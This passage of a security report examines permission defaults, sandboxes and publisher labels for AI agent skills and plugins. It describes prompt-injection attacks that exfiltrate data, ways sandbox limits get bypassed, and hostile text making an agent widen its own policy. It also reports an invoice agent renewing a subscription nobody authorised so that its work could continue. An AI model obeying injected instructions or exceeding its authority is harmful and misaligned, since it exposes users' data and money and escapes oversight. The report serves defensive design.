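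The host can run the skill in a separate session with a fresh context and apply the skill's profile to every tool call there, so it doesn't have to work out what prompted each call once the text has loaded. The main session then receives only the result, which it should still treat as untrusted text.

### Shell access

A shell command can read files, contact servers and start other programs, so permission to run commands can undo most of the other limits. In an example from UT Austin lecture slides, a rule stops Claude's file-reading tool from opening the user's SSH keys, but the command `cat ~/.ssh/id_ed25519` prints one of them in the shell. Guidance from the University of Vermont describes the file tools and the shell as two paths to the same files, and warns that a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other.

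Even a list of apparently safe commands can let an attacker run arbitrary code. Coding agents routinely need `pytest`, which runs a project's tests, and `npm install`, which adds libraries. NVIDIA's testers consider both equivalent to running arbitrary code if an attacker can influence their inputs. An attacker who writes a test or publishes a library that the command uses can choose the code it runs. The testers also describe asking an agent to install a malicious library from a code repository. The request looks like ordinary development work, and the library's code runs during installation. The exception for packages should therefore cover named packages from an approved registry and exclude installation from arbitrary addresses.

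The other limits hold only if the operating system enforces them on the process itself, so that every program the process starts inherits them. If `upload.py` started a shell, the shell would still have access only to the expense folders and the accounting service.

File and network limits also depend on each other. Anthropic warns that without network isolation, a compromised agent could send out the user's SSH keys, and without file isolation, it could tamper with the system to regain network access. Some exceptions grant much more access than they appear to. For example, a sandboxed program that can reach Docker's control socket, which other programs use to send Docker commands, can effectively take over the whole machine.

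Many sandboxes share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else running on it, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. NVIDIA recommends using a virtual machine with its own kernel where possible. This precaution is probably excessive for a script that reformats expense reports, but easier to justify for a component that regularly builds and runs unfamiliar code.

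### Dangerous combinations and the lethal trifecta

A host that judges permissions one at a time will miss the risks of combining them. A component that can read credentials and access the network can send those credentials out. It would have no direct way to do so without network access, and little to steal if it couldn't read anything sensitive. OpenAI recommends reviewing capabilities in combination as well as alone, and gives two examples of dangerous pairs: access to sensitive data with a way to send it outside, and a shell with unrestricted egress.

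*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the danger of an agent that can access private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate externally. This combination, the lethal trifecta, is dangerous even if every component is honest, because language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions they find in an email or on a web page. An attacker can therefore write to the agent and tell it to fetch the private data and send it out.

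GitHub's official MCP server had all three elements. It could read public issues, where an attacker could leave instructions. It could also read private repositories and create pull requests that exposed their contents. The elements can also come from different publishers. Someone might install a mail reader, a notes tool and a web tool that would each pass review alone. The host therefore has to check the combined permissions of everything active in the session. If a new component would complete the trifecta, the host has to refuse it or start it in a separate session.

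Outbound channels are easy to overlook when adding up these permissions. Willison notes that loading an image or giving the user a link to click may be enough to leak stolen data, because the address can carry it. He also distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web application security. He advises people who combine their own tools to avoid the trifecta altogether.

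Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a rule for designers. It says that until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" extends Willison's third element to actions such as making a booking or altering a record. One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant that searches the web and has the user's personal information. The assistant stays within the rule because a person confirms each reservation or payment, and it visits only addresses from trusted sources.

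Under Meta's rule, an unknown skill has the first property as soon as it loads, because its own text is untrustworthy input. The host can then safely add only one of the other two. Expense-upload needs both, because it reads private reports and sends them out. It also reads receipts from hotels and restaurants, which could contain hidden instructions. The rule would therefore require a person or some other reliable check to approve its uploads.

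A component with only two of the properties can still do harm. A skill that reads untrusted text and can change records could file false claims without seeing any private data. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the worst consequences of prompt injection, and as a supplement to least privilege.

### The expense skill with and without a profile

A profile for expense-upload could be short:

```
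component:       expense-upload
default:         deny
read:            ~/Expenses/2026-10/
write:           ~/Expenses/outbox/
run:             upload.py, in a sandbox with these limits
network:         api.ledger.example, to create draft claims only
secret:          accounting token, added by the host, never readable
packages:        none
persistence:     none
host settings:   no changes
other tools:     none
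context:         separate session, when the user invokes the skill
before upload:   show the user every payee and total
```

The network entry specifies an operation as well as a domain, which takes more work to enforce. A proxy that can read only the domain can't distinguish a request that creates a draft from one that deletes something, because encryption hides the rest of the request. But a proxy that inserts the token has to decrypt the request anyway, so it can also check the operation.

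To see what the profile changes, suppose the user can open and edit 200,000 files on the laptop, including the month's 60 expense reports. The laptop also holds 40 passwords, keys and tokens. These numbers are invented, but the contrast would be similar on most work computers.

| What the skill can reach | Without the profile | With the profile |
|---|---|---|
| User's files it can read | 200,000 | 60 |
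| Existing files it can change | 200,000 | 0 |
| Secrets it can read | 40 | 0 |
| Secrets it can use | 40 | 1 |
| Internet domains it can contact | Any | 1 |

OpenAI uses "reachable surface" for the data, actions and destinations available to an agent, and "effective blast radius" for the harm still possible after controls. The table measures reachable surface much better than effective blast radius, because it counts a holiday photo and a bank statement equally. The 60 reports may contain home addresses and card details, and the one remaining token gives access to the company's accounts.

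A malicious version of expense-upload could still raise an amount or replace a payee before uploading a claim. A benign version might do the same if a hotel's receipt contained a hidden instruction. A user who was shown every payee and total would probably notice an unfamiliar payee, but could easily miss a modest increase in one of 60 claims. The skill could also return a misleading summary, or a link that discloses part of a report when the user clicks it.

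If the token gave full access to the accounting service and the proxy didn't check operations, the skill could also delete claims or read colleagues' claims. It might also send the reports to the attacker's account at the same service by supplying the attacker's token. A proxy that always overwrites the login details would stop the simplest version of this attack, since the reports would go to the user's own account.

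An agent can cause harm even when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to sign a contract. A list of approved vendors and a spending cap wouldn't prevent this, so the organisation needs a separate approval for new commitments.

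### The usability objection

Strict defaults block some legitimate work. Anthropic's documentation lists `docker` and `watchman`, a program that monitors files for changes, as incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox. Codex CLI also completed fewer tasks under SkillGuard. When a new skill fails, the user may not know which rule stopped it, and the quickest fix is to turn the protection off. A publisher tired of complaints could recommend doing so in the installation instructions.

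OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed tools, and Metere expects people who face constant prompts to approve them automatically. If enough people respond in these ways, a looser default that they leave on would protect them better than a strict one. None of these sources measures how many people do, but the risk is plausible enough that a strict default should be designed to cause as few failures as possible.

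When the host holds the tokens, the component makes its request as usual and the proxy adds the credential. This avoids one of the most common conflicts, where the user has to choose between using a skill and keeping a key safe.

Narrow exceptions help when the default restrictions break a tool. If a sandboxed tool needs to write outside the project, Anthropic recommends allowing the specific folder rather than running the tool outside the sandbox. Users can only do this if the host explains the failure. OpenAI suggests telling operators which boundary stopped a task and what evidence would justify an exception. If expense-upload fails, a user who sees "blocked: tried to read last month's folder" can decide whether to allow that folder, while a user who sees only "upload failed" is more likely to disable the sandbox.

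With presets for common functions, most people wouldn't have to write a profile. The preset for a document reader could allow access to selected files but not the network, and the one for a web researcher could allow access to the web but not private files. An uploader's preset could allow access to one folder, one domain and one token held by the host. This would suit expense-upload once the user had named the folder, domain and token.

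Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a related system for companies. Each role has a ceiling on its permissions, a classifier narrows them to the task, and the company's policy forbids certain combinations. To develop the policy, Noyan generated 600 synthetic tasks and labelled each with the minimum permissions it required, from a set of 15. Revising the tasks and the policy together reduced violations of the role ceilings from 46 to 3. This suggests that a modest set of presets could cover a lot of routine office work, although the fit is partly due to adjusting both the tasks and the policy. Noyan does not claim that the result shows how well the system would perform.

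Very few skills need scheduled jobs, and hardly any have a good reason to edit the host's settings or see a raw credential, so a host can also deny all three by default without breaking much. Restrictions on file and network access cause most of the failures in legitimate skills, so presets and clear error messages would help most there.

Software development components are the hardest to accommodate because they may need to run arbitrary code, install packages and contact several domains, and no narrow preset allows all of that. A reasonable compromise is to run the component in a disposable virtual machine that contains a copy of the project and no secrets, and that can connect only to approved package registries. The component can then work without constant refusals. The user still has to review its changes before copying them back, because the copied code will run with the user's full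 access.

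## Defaults in current agent products and in the rules

If someone installed expense-upload in a mainstream coding agent today, it would mostly run under the limits the host applies to the whole session. Hosts differ a great deal in how strict those limits are by default and in which kinds of component they cover.

### Claude Code's sandbox and the parts of a plugin

A Claude Code plugin is a directory that can hold skills, MCP servers and hooks, so one installation may add several kinds of component. The plugin starts enabled unless its publisher or marketplace chose otherwise, and its servers and hooks then run even in sessions where nobody asks for them. Anthropic sorts marketplaces into official, community and third-party tiers, but warns that a plugin from any tier can run code with the user's privileges. In *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, written for Red Hat, Kapner (2026) describes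 the marketplace as a system of implicit trust with no central vetting, code signing or runtime sandboxing.

Claude Code has a sandbox for shell commands, but Anthropic leaves it off by default. When it is on, sandboxed commands can write only to the working directory, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. Connecting to a new domain requires approval from the user or, in auto mode, from a classifier. The sandbox covers only some of what a plugin can contain.

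| Part of a plugin | When it loads or runs | Does the shell sandbox confine it? |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The model normally sees its name and description on every turn, and its full text on use | Only the shell commands the model runs for it |
| Hook | At set moments, such as after every edit | No |
| Local MCP server | Alongside every session | No |
| Monitor, a background command that reports to the model | From the start of the session, by default | No |

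The publisher therefore decides whether the sandbox applies. If the model runs `upload.py` on instructions from expense-upload, the script stays inside the sandbox. If the publisher packages the same script as a hook, it runs with the user's full access even with the sandbox on.

Commands meant for the sandbox can also run outside it. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a Linux package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has set it to exit instead. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may retry it outside. In manual mode the user has to approve the retry, and in auto mode a classifier decides. But an existing rule that allows the command also approves the retry, so a user who once allowed all `curl` commands would get no prompt when one was retried outside the sandbox.

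Anthropic offers a separate sandbox runtime that confines the entire Claude Code process, including file tools, MCP servers and hooks, without Docker. With it, a publisher can't escape confinement by shipping code as a hook instead of a script. But all components still share one boundary, so if the user allows the accounting service's domain for expense-upload, a weather skill in the same session can connect to it too.

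### Stricter rules for outside components

Claude Code treats some third-party material more strictly than the user's own. A plugin can include sub-agents, which are separate agents with their own instructions that the main model can delegate work to. According to the September 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Plugins reference*, these sub-agents can't use the `hooks`, `mcpServers` or `permissionMode` fields "for security reasons". The restriction on `permissionMode` matters most, because it prevents a third-party sub-agent from choosing a more permissive mode for itself. The other two achieve less, since the same plugin can supply hooks and MCP servers elsewhere in its folder, and those servers start automatically when the user enables the plugin.

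Plugins can also come with default settings. According to the October edition of Anthropic's *Plugins reference*, Claude Code applies only two of these, `agent` and `subagentStatusLine`, and ignores the rest. So a publisher can't, for example, use a plugin's settings to approve every shell command. But a hook runs with the user's permissions, so a malicious one could edit the user's settings file.

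Claude Code handles formatting errors less safely in sub-agents from plugins than in a user's own. A sub-agent's header can list tools it must not use, such as those for writing and editing files. If Claude Code can't parse the header of a user's own sub-agent, it skips the file. If the sub-agent came from a plugin, Anthropic says Claude Code loads it anyway and ignores every field, so a formatting mistake could remove the restrictions the publisher meant to set.

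The strictest treatment applies to plugins stored in a code repository's own skills folder. Claude Code loads one only after the user has accepted a trust dialog for that folder, and trusting the parent folder isn't enough. The user then has to approve each of the plugin's MCP servers, and its monitors don't load at all. None of these restrictions apply to a plugin in the user's personal skills folder. Anthropic's reasoning is that a repository's content doesn't come from the user, but people also put strangers' plugins in their personal folders. Copying the repository's plugin there removes the restrictions, even though the user knows no more about its author than before.

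New MCP servers normally need the user's trust as well, although Anthropic turns this check off in non-interactive runs.

Plugins get more access to secrets than the proxy arrangement for expense-upload would allow. A plugin can ask for a token when the user enables it. Claude Code keeps the token in the system's credential store and puts a placeholder in any skill text the model reads. According to Anthropic, it also passes the token to the plugin's hook processes, so the plugin's third-party code can read the token even though it is hidden from the model.

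### Codex, Gemini CLI and self-hosted agents

Codex starts with tighter limits. The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox that the operating system enforces from the first run. Commands have no network access and can write only to the workspace and temporary folders, and Codex asks the user before exceeding these limits. Within the workspace, the `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders stay read-only where they exist, which protects some of the files that could change how the agent or its tools behave later. Under these defaults, `upload.py` could reformat reports in the workspace but would need approval to send them anywhere.

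A user who grants that approval permanently may allow connections to more than one domain. Turning on `network_access` in the sandbox settings gives commands unrestricted outbound connections. Limiting them to named domains takes more work, because the user must also turn on a second feature, `network_proxy`, which is off by default.

Codex restricts reading files less than writing them. To stop it from reading local secrets, users can add a rule to a named permission profile, which OpenAI describes as a reusable set of file and network limits. Codex's cloud version is more cautious with secrets, making them available while it installs software and removing them before the agent starts work.

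Codex's sandbox applies to commands the model generates, including scripts it runs on a skill's instructions, which all get the same access. OpenAI doesn't describe the sandbox as covering an MCP server that runs as a separate program. For those servers, Codex relies partly on approvals. It always requires approval for a tool call if the developer has labeled the tool destructive, but a malicious developer can leave that label off.

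Google's Gemini CLI enables a newly installed extension in every workspace by default, according to Google's *Extension reference*. The installer asks the user to acknowledge the security risks, but the `--consent` option skips that question. *Trusted Folders* describes a feature that asks before loading settings from a project, but this feature is off by default. Gemini CLI also supports gVisor, a sandbox that reduces the risk of a shared kernel by handling a container's system calls in a separate one. Users have to select gVisor explicitly, according to *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*.

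In early 2026, OpenClaw ran tools for its main session directly on the user's machine by default, with Docker containers as an option. Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, also ran commands locally unless the user chose an isolated environment. It asked for approval when a command matched a pattern it classed as dangerous. Under these defaults, a skill installed on either system had ambient authority. Both projects change quickly, so the defaults may now be different.

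### What administrators can lock

Organisations can take some of these decisions away from users. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains how to install a policy that overrides nearly every other setting in Claude Code. An administrator can block particular file reads, disable the mode that bypasses permission prompts, and make Claude Code ignore permission rules set by users and projects. Administrators can also lock the list of domains that sandboxed commands may contact and restrict which plugin marketplaces people can add.

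To make the shell sandbox compulsory, an administrator has to turn it on, make Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, and disable retrying commands outside it. Even then, hooks and local MCP servers run outside the sandbox unless the whole Claude Code process runs in a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime.

A policy may also fail to reach some sessions. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source of managed settings and ignores most settings from the others, without warning the user. If a company keeps its rules in a file on each laptop, most of them could stop applying when somebody adds a policy in Anthropic's web console. Sessions in Cowork, another Anthropic product that runs on Claude Code, don't fetch the console's policy, and remote Cowork sessions have no on-device policy either.

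OpenAI restricts its own staff to Codex's read-only and workspace-write sandbox modes, which rules out full access. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* also describes a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Gemini CLI's enterprise controls can block "yolo" mode, in which the agent acts without asking, and Google's *Enterprise Admin Controls* lists this restriction as enabled by default. Administrators can also switch extensions on or off, and users can't override the choice locally.

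These controls cap what a session can do or block components outright. A company could use them to ban the marketplace that lists expense-upload, or to allow the accounting service's domain for everyone's commands. To allow that domain for expense-upload alone, the host would have to identify which component is making the connection.

### Runtimes that deny by default

Microsoft released Wassette in August 2025 as a runtime that does set limits for each component. It runs tools as WebAssembly, a program format in which code can reach files and the network only through functions the runtime provides. A tool starts with no such access and gets what its policy lists. If somebody rebuilt expense-upload's script for Wassette, its policy could look like this:

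```yaml
version: "1.0"
description: "Upload expense reports"
permissions:
  storage:
    allow:
      - uri: "fs://Expenses/2026-10/**"
        access: ["read"]
      - uri: "fs://Expenses/outbox/**"
        access: ["read", "write"]
  network:
    allow:
      - host: "api.ledger.example"
  environment:
    allow:
      - key: "LEDGER_TOKEN"
```

The first line gives the version of the policy format, and the second describes the policy for a human reader. The `storage` section lets the tool read October's reports, and read and write files in the outbox. The `network` entry names the one host the tool can contact. The last entry passes in one environment variable, the token for the accounting service. Wassette blocks access to any folder, host or variable that the policy doesn't list.

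This policy is looser than the previous section's profile for expense-upload in two ways. It allows any request to the host, including one that deletes a claim, while the profile allowed the skill only to create draft claims. The tool also holds the token itself. It can't send the token to an arbitrary server, but it could write the token to the outbox or return it to the model.

Wassette also gives the agent tools for granting a component more access. If the host approves tool calls automatically, hostile text could cause the model to widen the policy. NVIDIA recommends keeping configuration out of an agent's reach because of this danger. Developers also have to rebuild existing scripts and servers as WebAssembly to run them in Wassette, and the runtime does not confine a skill that consists only of text.

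NVIDIA's own runtime, OpenShell, avoids the rebuilding by putting the whole agent in a sandbox and blocking outbound connections that its policy doesn't allow. An operator can allow some kinds of web request and block others, for example to let the agent read a service's records but not change them. But the policy applies to the whole sandbox, so every skill in it has the same network access.

Microsoft has brought a similar idea to Windows, with a registry that agents use to find MCP servers on the computer. According to Microsoft's November 2025 description of the preview, registered servers run in a contained environment by default, and administrators can manage the registry by policy. This protects users only when their agent uses the registry. If a user adds a server directly to an agent's configuration, it runs under that agent's rules.

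### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, requires many software makers to provide secure defaults. Under its first annex, products must "be made available on the market with a secure by default configuration", unless the manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. Manufacturers must also limit the ways an attacker could get in and protect against unauthorised access. These duties depend on the manufacturer's assessment of the product's risks, so the law doesn't prescribe a sandbox, a blocked network or any other specific default.

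Under the regulation as adopted, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. From 11 December 2027, they must also provide a secure default configuration. Products on the market before that date have to meet this requirement only if their makers substantially modify them afterwards. Manufacturers that break the essential requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

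The regulation covers software and hardware that connect to a device or network and that someone supplies in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A commercial agent program that customers install on their own computers fits this description fairly clearly. It is much less clear whether a skill does, because the regulation defines software as computer code and most skills contain only prose. On an ordinary reading of the definition, prose instructions are not code, though one could argue that they should count as code because they make an agent act. A skill with a script is easier to classify as software.

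Whether the regulation applies also depends on the publisher's purpose. It probably doesn't cover a hobbyist who shares a skill and earns nothing from it, but it may well cover a company that gives one away to attract customers to its paid service. An MCP server offered only as an online service is also an uncertain case, because the regulation covers remote processing mainly when it is part of a product.

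Manufacturers must also exercise due diligence when they integrate third-party components. This duty clearly covers a library that a developer builds into an agent program, but less clearly covers a skill that the user installs later, because the manufacturer never chose it. However, the host's settings control what that skill can reach, and those settings are part of the manufacturer's product. The duty of secure configuration could therefore require sensible limits on outside components even if no skill counts as a product itself.

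### Guidance in the United States

The nearest American equivalent binds federal agencies, not software makers in general. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). For systems where a breach would have moderate or serious consequences, NIST's baselines call for allowing only approved programs to run and for denying network traffic by default. Agencies can adjust the baselines to their circumstances, and private companies can adopt them voluntarily. NIST wrote the controls for conventional programs, so an agency could approve an agent and comply with the rule on approved software without reviewing the text-only skills its staff add to it.

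Guidance written for agents is newer and mostly advisory. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was still asking the public how organisations should secure agents. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security flaws, includes over-privileged skills as a separate risk in its voluntary *Agentic Skills Top 10*. The separate entry gives reviewers a reason to check for excess access even in skills that aren't malicious.

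The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners gave software makers broader advice in *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023). They recommend that products be secure without extra configuration, and that makers replace hardening guides, which explain how to turn protections on, with "loosening guides", which explain the risks of turning them off. Codex's shell sandbox is closer to this advice than Claude Code's because it is on by default, while Claude Code users have to find theirs and turn it on.

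## What a verified publisher label establishes

These limits depend very little on who wrote a component, but marketplaces give users some information about the author, often through a label such as "verified", "official" or "trusted".

Suppose expense-upload appears in a marketplace with a blue tick beside the name Ledger, the company that runs the accounting service. A user could take the tick to mean any of four things:

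- Identity: Ledger published the skill.
- Integrity: the user's copy is the one Ledger published.
- Review: somebody examined the skill and found it acceptable.
- Behaviour: the skill does only what its description states.

### How one claim can hold while the next fails

Ledger might prove to the marketplace that it controls ledger.example, which establishes its identity reasonably well. But a user could still download a copy of the skill from a forum after somebody has added a line to `upload.py`. If the host uses only the skill's name to look up its verified mark, the altered copy gets the mark too. OX Security's *Can You Trust That Verified Symbol* describes this problem in Visual Studio Code and three other programming tools. In 2025 the company's researchers altered extensions and installed them from files, and the verified marks remained. Microsoft replied that an attacker couldn't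 publish such a copy in its marketplace, and that signature checks, which were on by default by then, would prevent the changes. OX Security found that the method still worked on 29 June 2025.

A digital signature protects the integrity of a skill's files. Ledger would calculate it from the files with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key could detect a later change. However, Ledger can sign a skill that nobody else has read, and a criminal can also produce a valid signature.

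Review doesn't guarantee how a component will behave, because a reviewer can miss something, and a script can fetch instructions from a web page that its author edits after the review. ClawHub added automated screening after the malicious campaigns of early 2026. Between February and May, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that the marketplace had not blocked.

A component can also have a false name and still do exactly what it says it does. According to eSecurity Planet's *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*, the security company Manifold found 23 plugins on ClawHub that had names beginning with `@openclaw` or `@clawhub` but that belonged to unrelated accounts. All 23 could run code. Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* treats such a name as a risk even when the code isn't malicious. A user who trusts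 OpenClaw might install the next version without looking at it, even though a stranger would decide what it contained.

### Labels based on a name

The official MCP Registry, which Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft support, ties each server's name to an account or a domain. If Ledger offered expense-upload as an MCP server, it could publish it as `example.ledger/expense-upload`, with the domain name reversed. Ledger would create a key pair and put the public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website. It would then sign its login with the private key, and the registry would check the signature against the public key. A developer without a domain can log in through GitHub and use a name such as `io.github.alice/weather-server`.

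The Model Context Protocol project now lets only owners of a GitHub organisation publish under its name. Previously, any member could do so, and could therefore have overwritten the organisation's entries.

These checks show that whoever published an entry controlled the account or domain at the time. They don't establish who alice is, or whether the owner of ledger-expenses.example is connected to Ledger. They also don't cover the server's code, because the registry holds only metadata, such as where to find the package and how to start it. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the project leaves security scanning to package registries such as npm and to the marketplaces that use its data, and advises hosts to rely on those marketplaces instead of reading the registry directly.

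Google Cloud's Agent Registry, where customers register skills for their own projects, makes a cruder distinction. Each skill's identifier contains a publisher's prefix, and *Review skill publisher details* explains that only Google can create, change or delete publishers. Google uses prefixes such as `cloud.google.com` for the skills it manages, and every skill a customer registers gets the prefix `private-`. This stops customers from passing off a skill as Google's, but it doesn't help anyone identify other authors. If a company registered Ledger's genuine skill and a stranger's imitation of it, both would have the prefix `private-`.

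Hermes Agent's "trusted" label depends on which repository a skill comes from. Nous Research's *Skills System* names the skills repositories of OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and NVIDIA as trusted. Skills from most other sources, including authors' personal websites, count as "community". The trusted repositories are listed in Hermes's source code, and the maintainers have to accept any addition, so the list reflects their confidence in a few organisations. A new skill gets the label as soon as one of those organisations adds it to its repository, although Hermes still scans the skill when a user installs it.

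To get the blue tick in Visual Studio Code's marketplace, a publisher must prove that it owns a domain and must have been in good standing on the marketplace for at least six months, according to Visual Studio Code's *Extension runtime security*. Koi's *A Letter to Microsoft* pointed out that a publisher once needed only a verified domain, which anyone could buy for $5. About 1,800 of the marketplace's 45,000 publishers had the tick when Koi looked. Sean (2025), a Microsoft product manager, described the stricter requirements in *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace*. The waiting period makes throwaway accounts less useful, but it won't stop an attacker who waits six months or takes over an established publisher's account.

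Microsoft also checks extensions for malware. The marketplace scans every new version with several antivirus engines, runs it in a clean virtual machine, and signs it so that the editor can check the file during installation. By June 2025, Microsoft had reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code that year and removed 110. Unverified publishers' extensions go through the same process, so the tick adds evidence about the publisher's identity and record but none about the file.

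### Labels based on an examination

The label "NVIDIA-Verified" covers much more, but NVIDIA gives it to skills from its own product teams, so the publisher and the examiner are the same company. In a blog post, NVIDIA defines "verified" as catalogued, scanned, signed and documented with a skill card, a file that describes the skill's owner, licence, dependencies and known risks. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* adds a live evaluation to the requirements. Before release, the skill goes through these steps:

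1. Automated checks look for licence problems, personal data, deceptive characters and security risks.
2. A comparison with the existing catalogue looks for duplicates.
3. Agents attempt a set of tasks in a sandbox, with and without the skill, to measure whether it improves their work.
4. The author completes the skill card, and a reviewer checks it.
5. NVIDIA signs the skill's directory.

The security scan checks for hidden instructions, suspicious scripts, and differences between a skill's stated purpose and what its files do. NVIDIA excludes the folders for artifacts and evaluations from the scan. A skill can also pass with a high-risk finding if someone records why they accepted it. That decision may be reasonable, such as when a deployment skill needs shell access, but a user who sees only the label won't know about the finding.

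The live evaluation measures a skill's usefulness, which a security scan can't measure. NVIDIA warns that a skill can pass every security check and still make an agent worse. But the skill's author supplies the tasks, so the evaluation is weak evidence of how the skill behaves in other situations. A version of expense-upload that altered only claims above €5,000 would do well if every test claim were smaller.

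The skill card is useful for finding out who maintains a skill and what its author expects it to access. But the card is only a declaration, and the skill's scripts can still contact a domain it doesn't list. NVIDIA therefore overstates the card's value when it claims that, because the agent loads the card alongside the skill, "no manual auditing per install is required".

NVIDIA's signature is the best evidence of integrity in any of these schemes. It covers every file and subdirectory in the skill, and users can check it after downloading, wherever they got the skill. But they have to run the check themselves, and the command NVIDIA gives them includes the option `--ignore-unsigned-files`, which makes the verifier ignore files that the signature doesn't cover.

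That option could let an attacker change what a script does without touching any signed file. When a Python script loads a library, Python normally looks first in the script's own folder. If `upload.py` used Python's standard `json` library, an attacker could place a file called `json.py` beside it, and the script would load that file instead. The signature would still pass the check. Without the option, the verifier should report the extra file.

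Several of ClawHub's own checks on strangers' components concern identity. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *ClawHub* documentation still required only that a publisher's account be at least a week old. Under the current rules in OpenClaw's *Publishing*, a publisher also needs a token that is valid for the owner named on the listing. If a plugin's name has a scope (the part beginning with @), the scope must match that owner. This rule is meant to prevent cases like the 23 plugins that Manifold found, but it doesn't help with plugins that have no scope. When Manifold did its review, only 557 of more than 1,500 plugins had a scope.

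When two parties claim the same name, ClawHub's staff decide the dispute. OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* lists the public evidence they accept, including trademarks, control of a domain and a project's GitHub history. ClawHub also rejects "verified", "official", "trusted" and similar words as topic tags on skills, so publishers can't use tags to give themselves such a label.

A feature called trusted publishing lets the people who manage a package choose one GitHub repository and one automated workflow that may release new versions. ClawHub can then confirm that a release came from that workflow, and the publisher doesn't have to keep a long-lived token in the repository, where it could be stolen. "Trusted" describes only the release route, since anyone who can publish a package can set this up, including a malicious author. Some releases still need an ordinary token, so some risk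 of theft remains.

New releases stay out of search and can't be installed until they pass automated security checks. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the audit mainly checks whether a component's name, summary, requested access and contents are consistent with each other. It rates the result separately from how much power the component has. An honest skill that publishes posts to a user's account might still be marked "Review" with medium risk. "Pass" means the audit found no visible issue above low risk, and OpenClaw says this is not a guarantee.

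Each ClawHub skill now has a card based on NVIDIA's format. The card lists the publisher, the skill's capabilities and the scan results. OpenClaw says ClawHub verifies these details itself instead of copying the publisher's description. The card is closer to evidence of how the skill behaves than a check of the publisher's name is, but it is still a prediction based on the skill's files.

For plugins in ClawHub's newer package format, OpenClaw also checks the download against a digest (a short fingerprint of the file) supplied by ClawHub. This catches damage or tampering on the way to the user. It wouldn't catch an intruder who changed both the file and the digest on ClawHub, but a signature made with the publisher's own key could.

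### Effects on installation and permissions

According to their documentation, none of the six schemes gives a component wider permissions at run time, though two can make a component easier to install. The table shows what each scheme supports and what its label changes at installation.

| Scheme | Identity | Integrity | Review | Behaviour | Effect on installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry name | Control of a GitHub account or domain | No | No | No | None |
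| Google Cloud publisher prefix | Separates Google's skills from all others | No | No | No | None |
| Hermes "trusted" | The skill is in a listed repository | No | Automated scan | No | Fewer blocks |
| Visual Studio Code tick | Control of a domain and six months' good standing | Marketplace signature, with or without a tick | Malware checks, with or without a tick | No | None |
| ClawHub checks | Control of the owner's account | Digest for newer plugin packages | Automated audit | Partial evidence from the audit | No warning for official plugins |
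| NVIDIA-Verified | NVIDIA's signing certificate | Signature over every file, if the user checks it | Scan, evaluation and reviewed card | Partial evidence from the scan and evaluation | None by itself |

Hermes's label has the largest effect. Hermes scans every skill that users install from its hub, and gives trusted repositories a more permissive policy. If the scan rates a community skill "caution", Hermes blocks the installation unless the user overrides it, but a trusted skill with the same rating installs normally. A "dangerous" rating blocks both, and the user can't override it. MolTrust's *Hermes Agent's skill trust model is a four-repo allowlist* (2026) reproduces these rules from the source code. MolTrust builds an identity system for agents, so it has a commercial interest in criticising a fixed allowlist, but its account is consistent with the official documentation.

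The label therefore reduces scrutiny when the scanner has found something questionable. That may be sensible if most "caution" findings in the four repositories are false alarms, but Nous Research doesn't give figures. The documentation describes no difference in how Hermes treats skills of different trust levels after installation. For example, if a skill declares that it needs an API key and the user supplies one, Hermes passes the key to the skill's scripts regardless of who wrote them.

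NVIDIA's label does not by itself affect permissions, and NVIDIA presents run-time controls such as OpenShell as separate products. But Hermes applies its more lenient installation rules to NVIDIA's skills because NVIDIA's repository is on its list.

OpenClaw warns users when they install a plugin from a community or other unofficial source, so they can check it before turning it on. Visual Studio Code asks users to confirm that they trust a third-party publisher the first time they install one of its extensions. Its documentation makes no exception for publishers with a blue tick. By confirming, the user also accepts the publishers of any extensions the new one depends on, whom the user may not know.

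In Visual Studio Code, every extension runs with the same permissions as the editor. Even one from an unverified publisher can read and write the user's files, connect to the internet and start other programs, so the verified publisher tick couldn't give an extension more access unless extensions without it started with less.

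## Earlier platforms that tied permissions to publisher identity

Some older platforms gave unknown code less access by default and let the publisher's identity help it qualify for more. Java did this for programs in web pages, Microsoft did it for .NET programs and later for apps that connect to work accounts, and Canonical does it for Linux packages. These platforms differed in how much access they granted based on identity and in how much harm resulted when the identity check failed.

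### Signed Java applets

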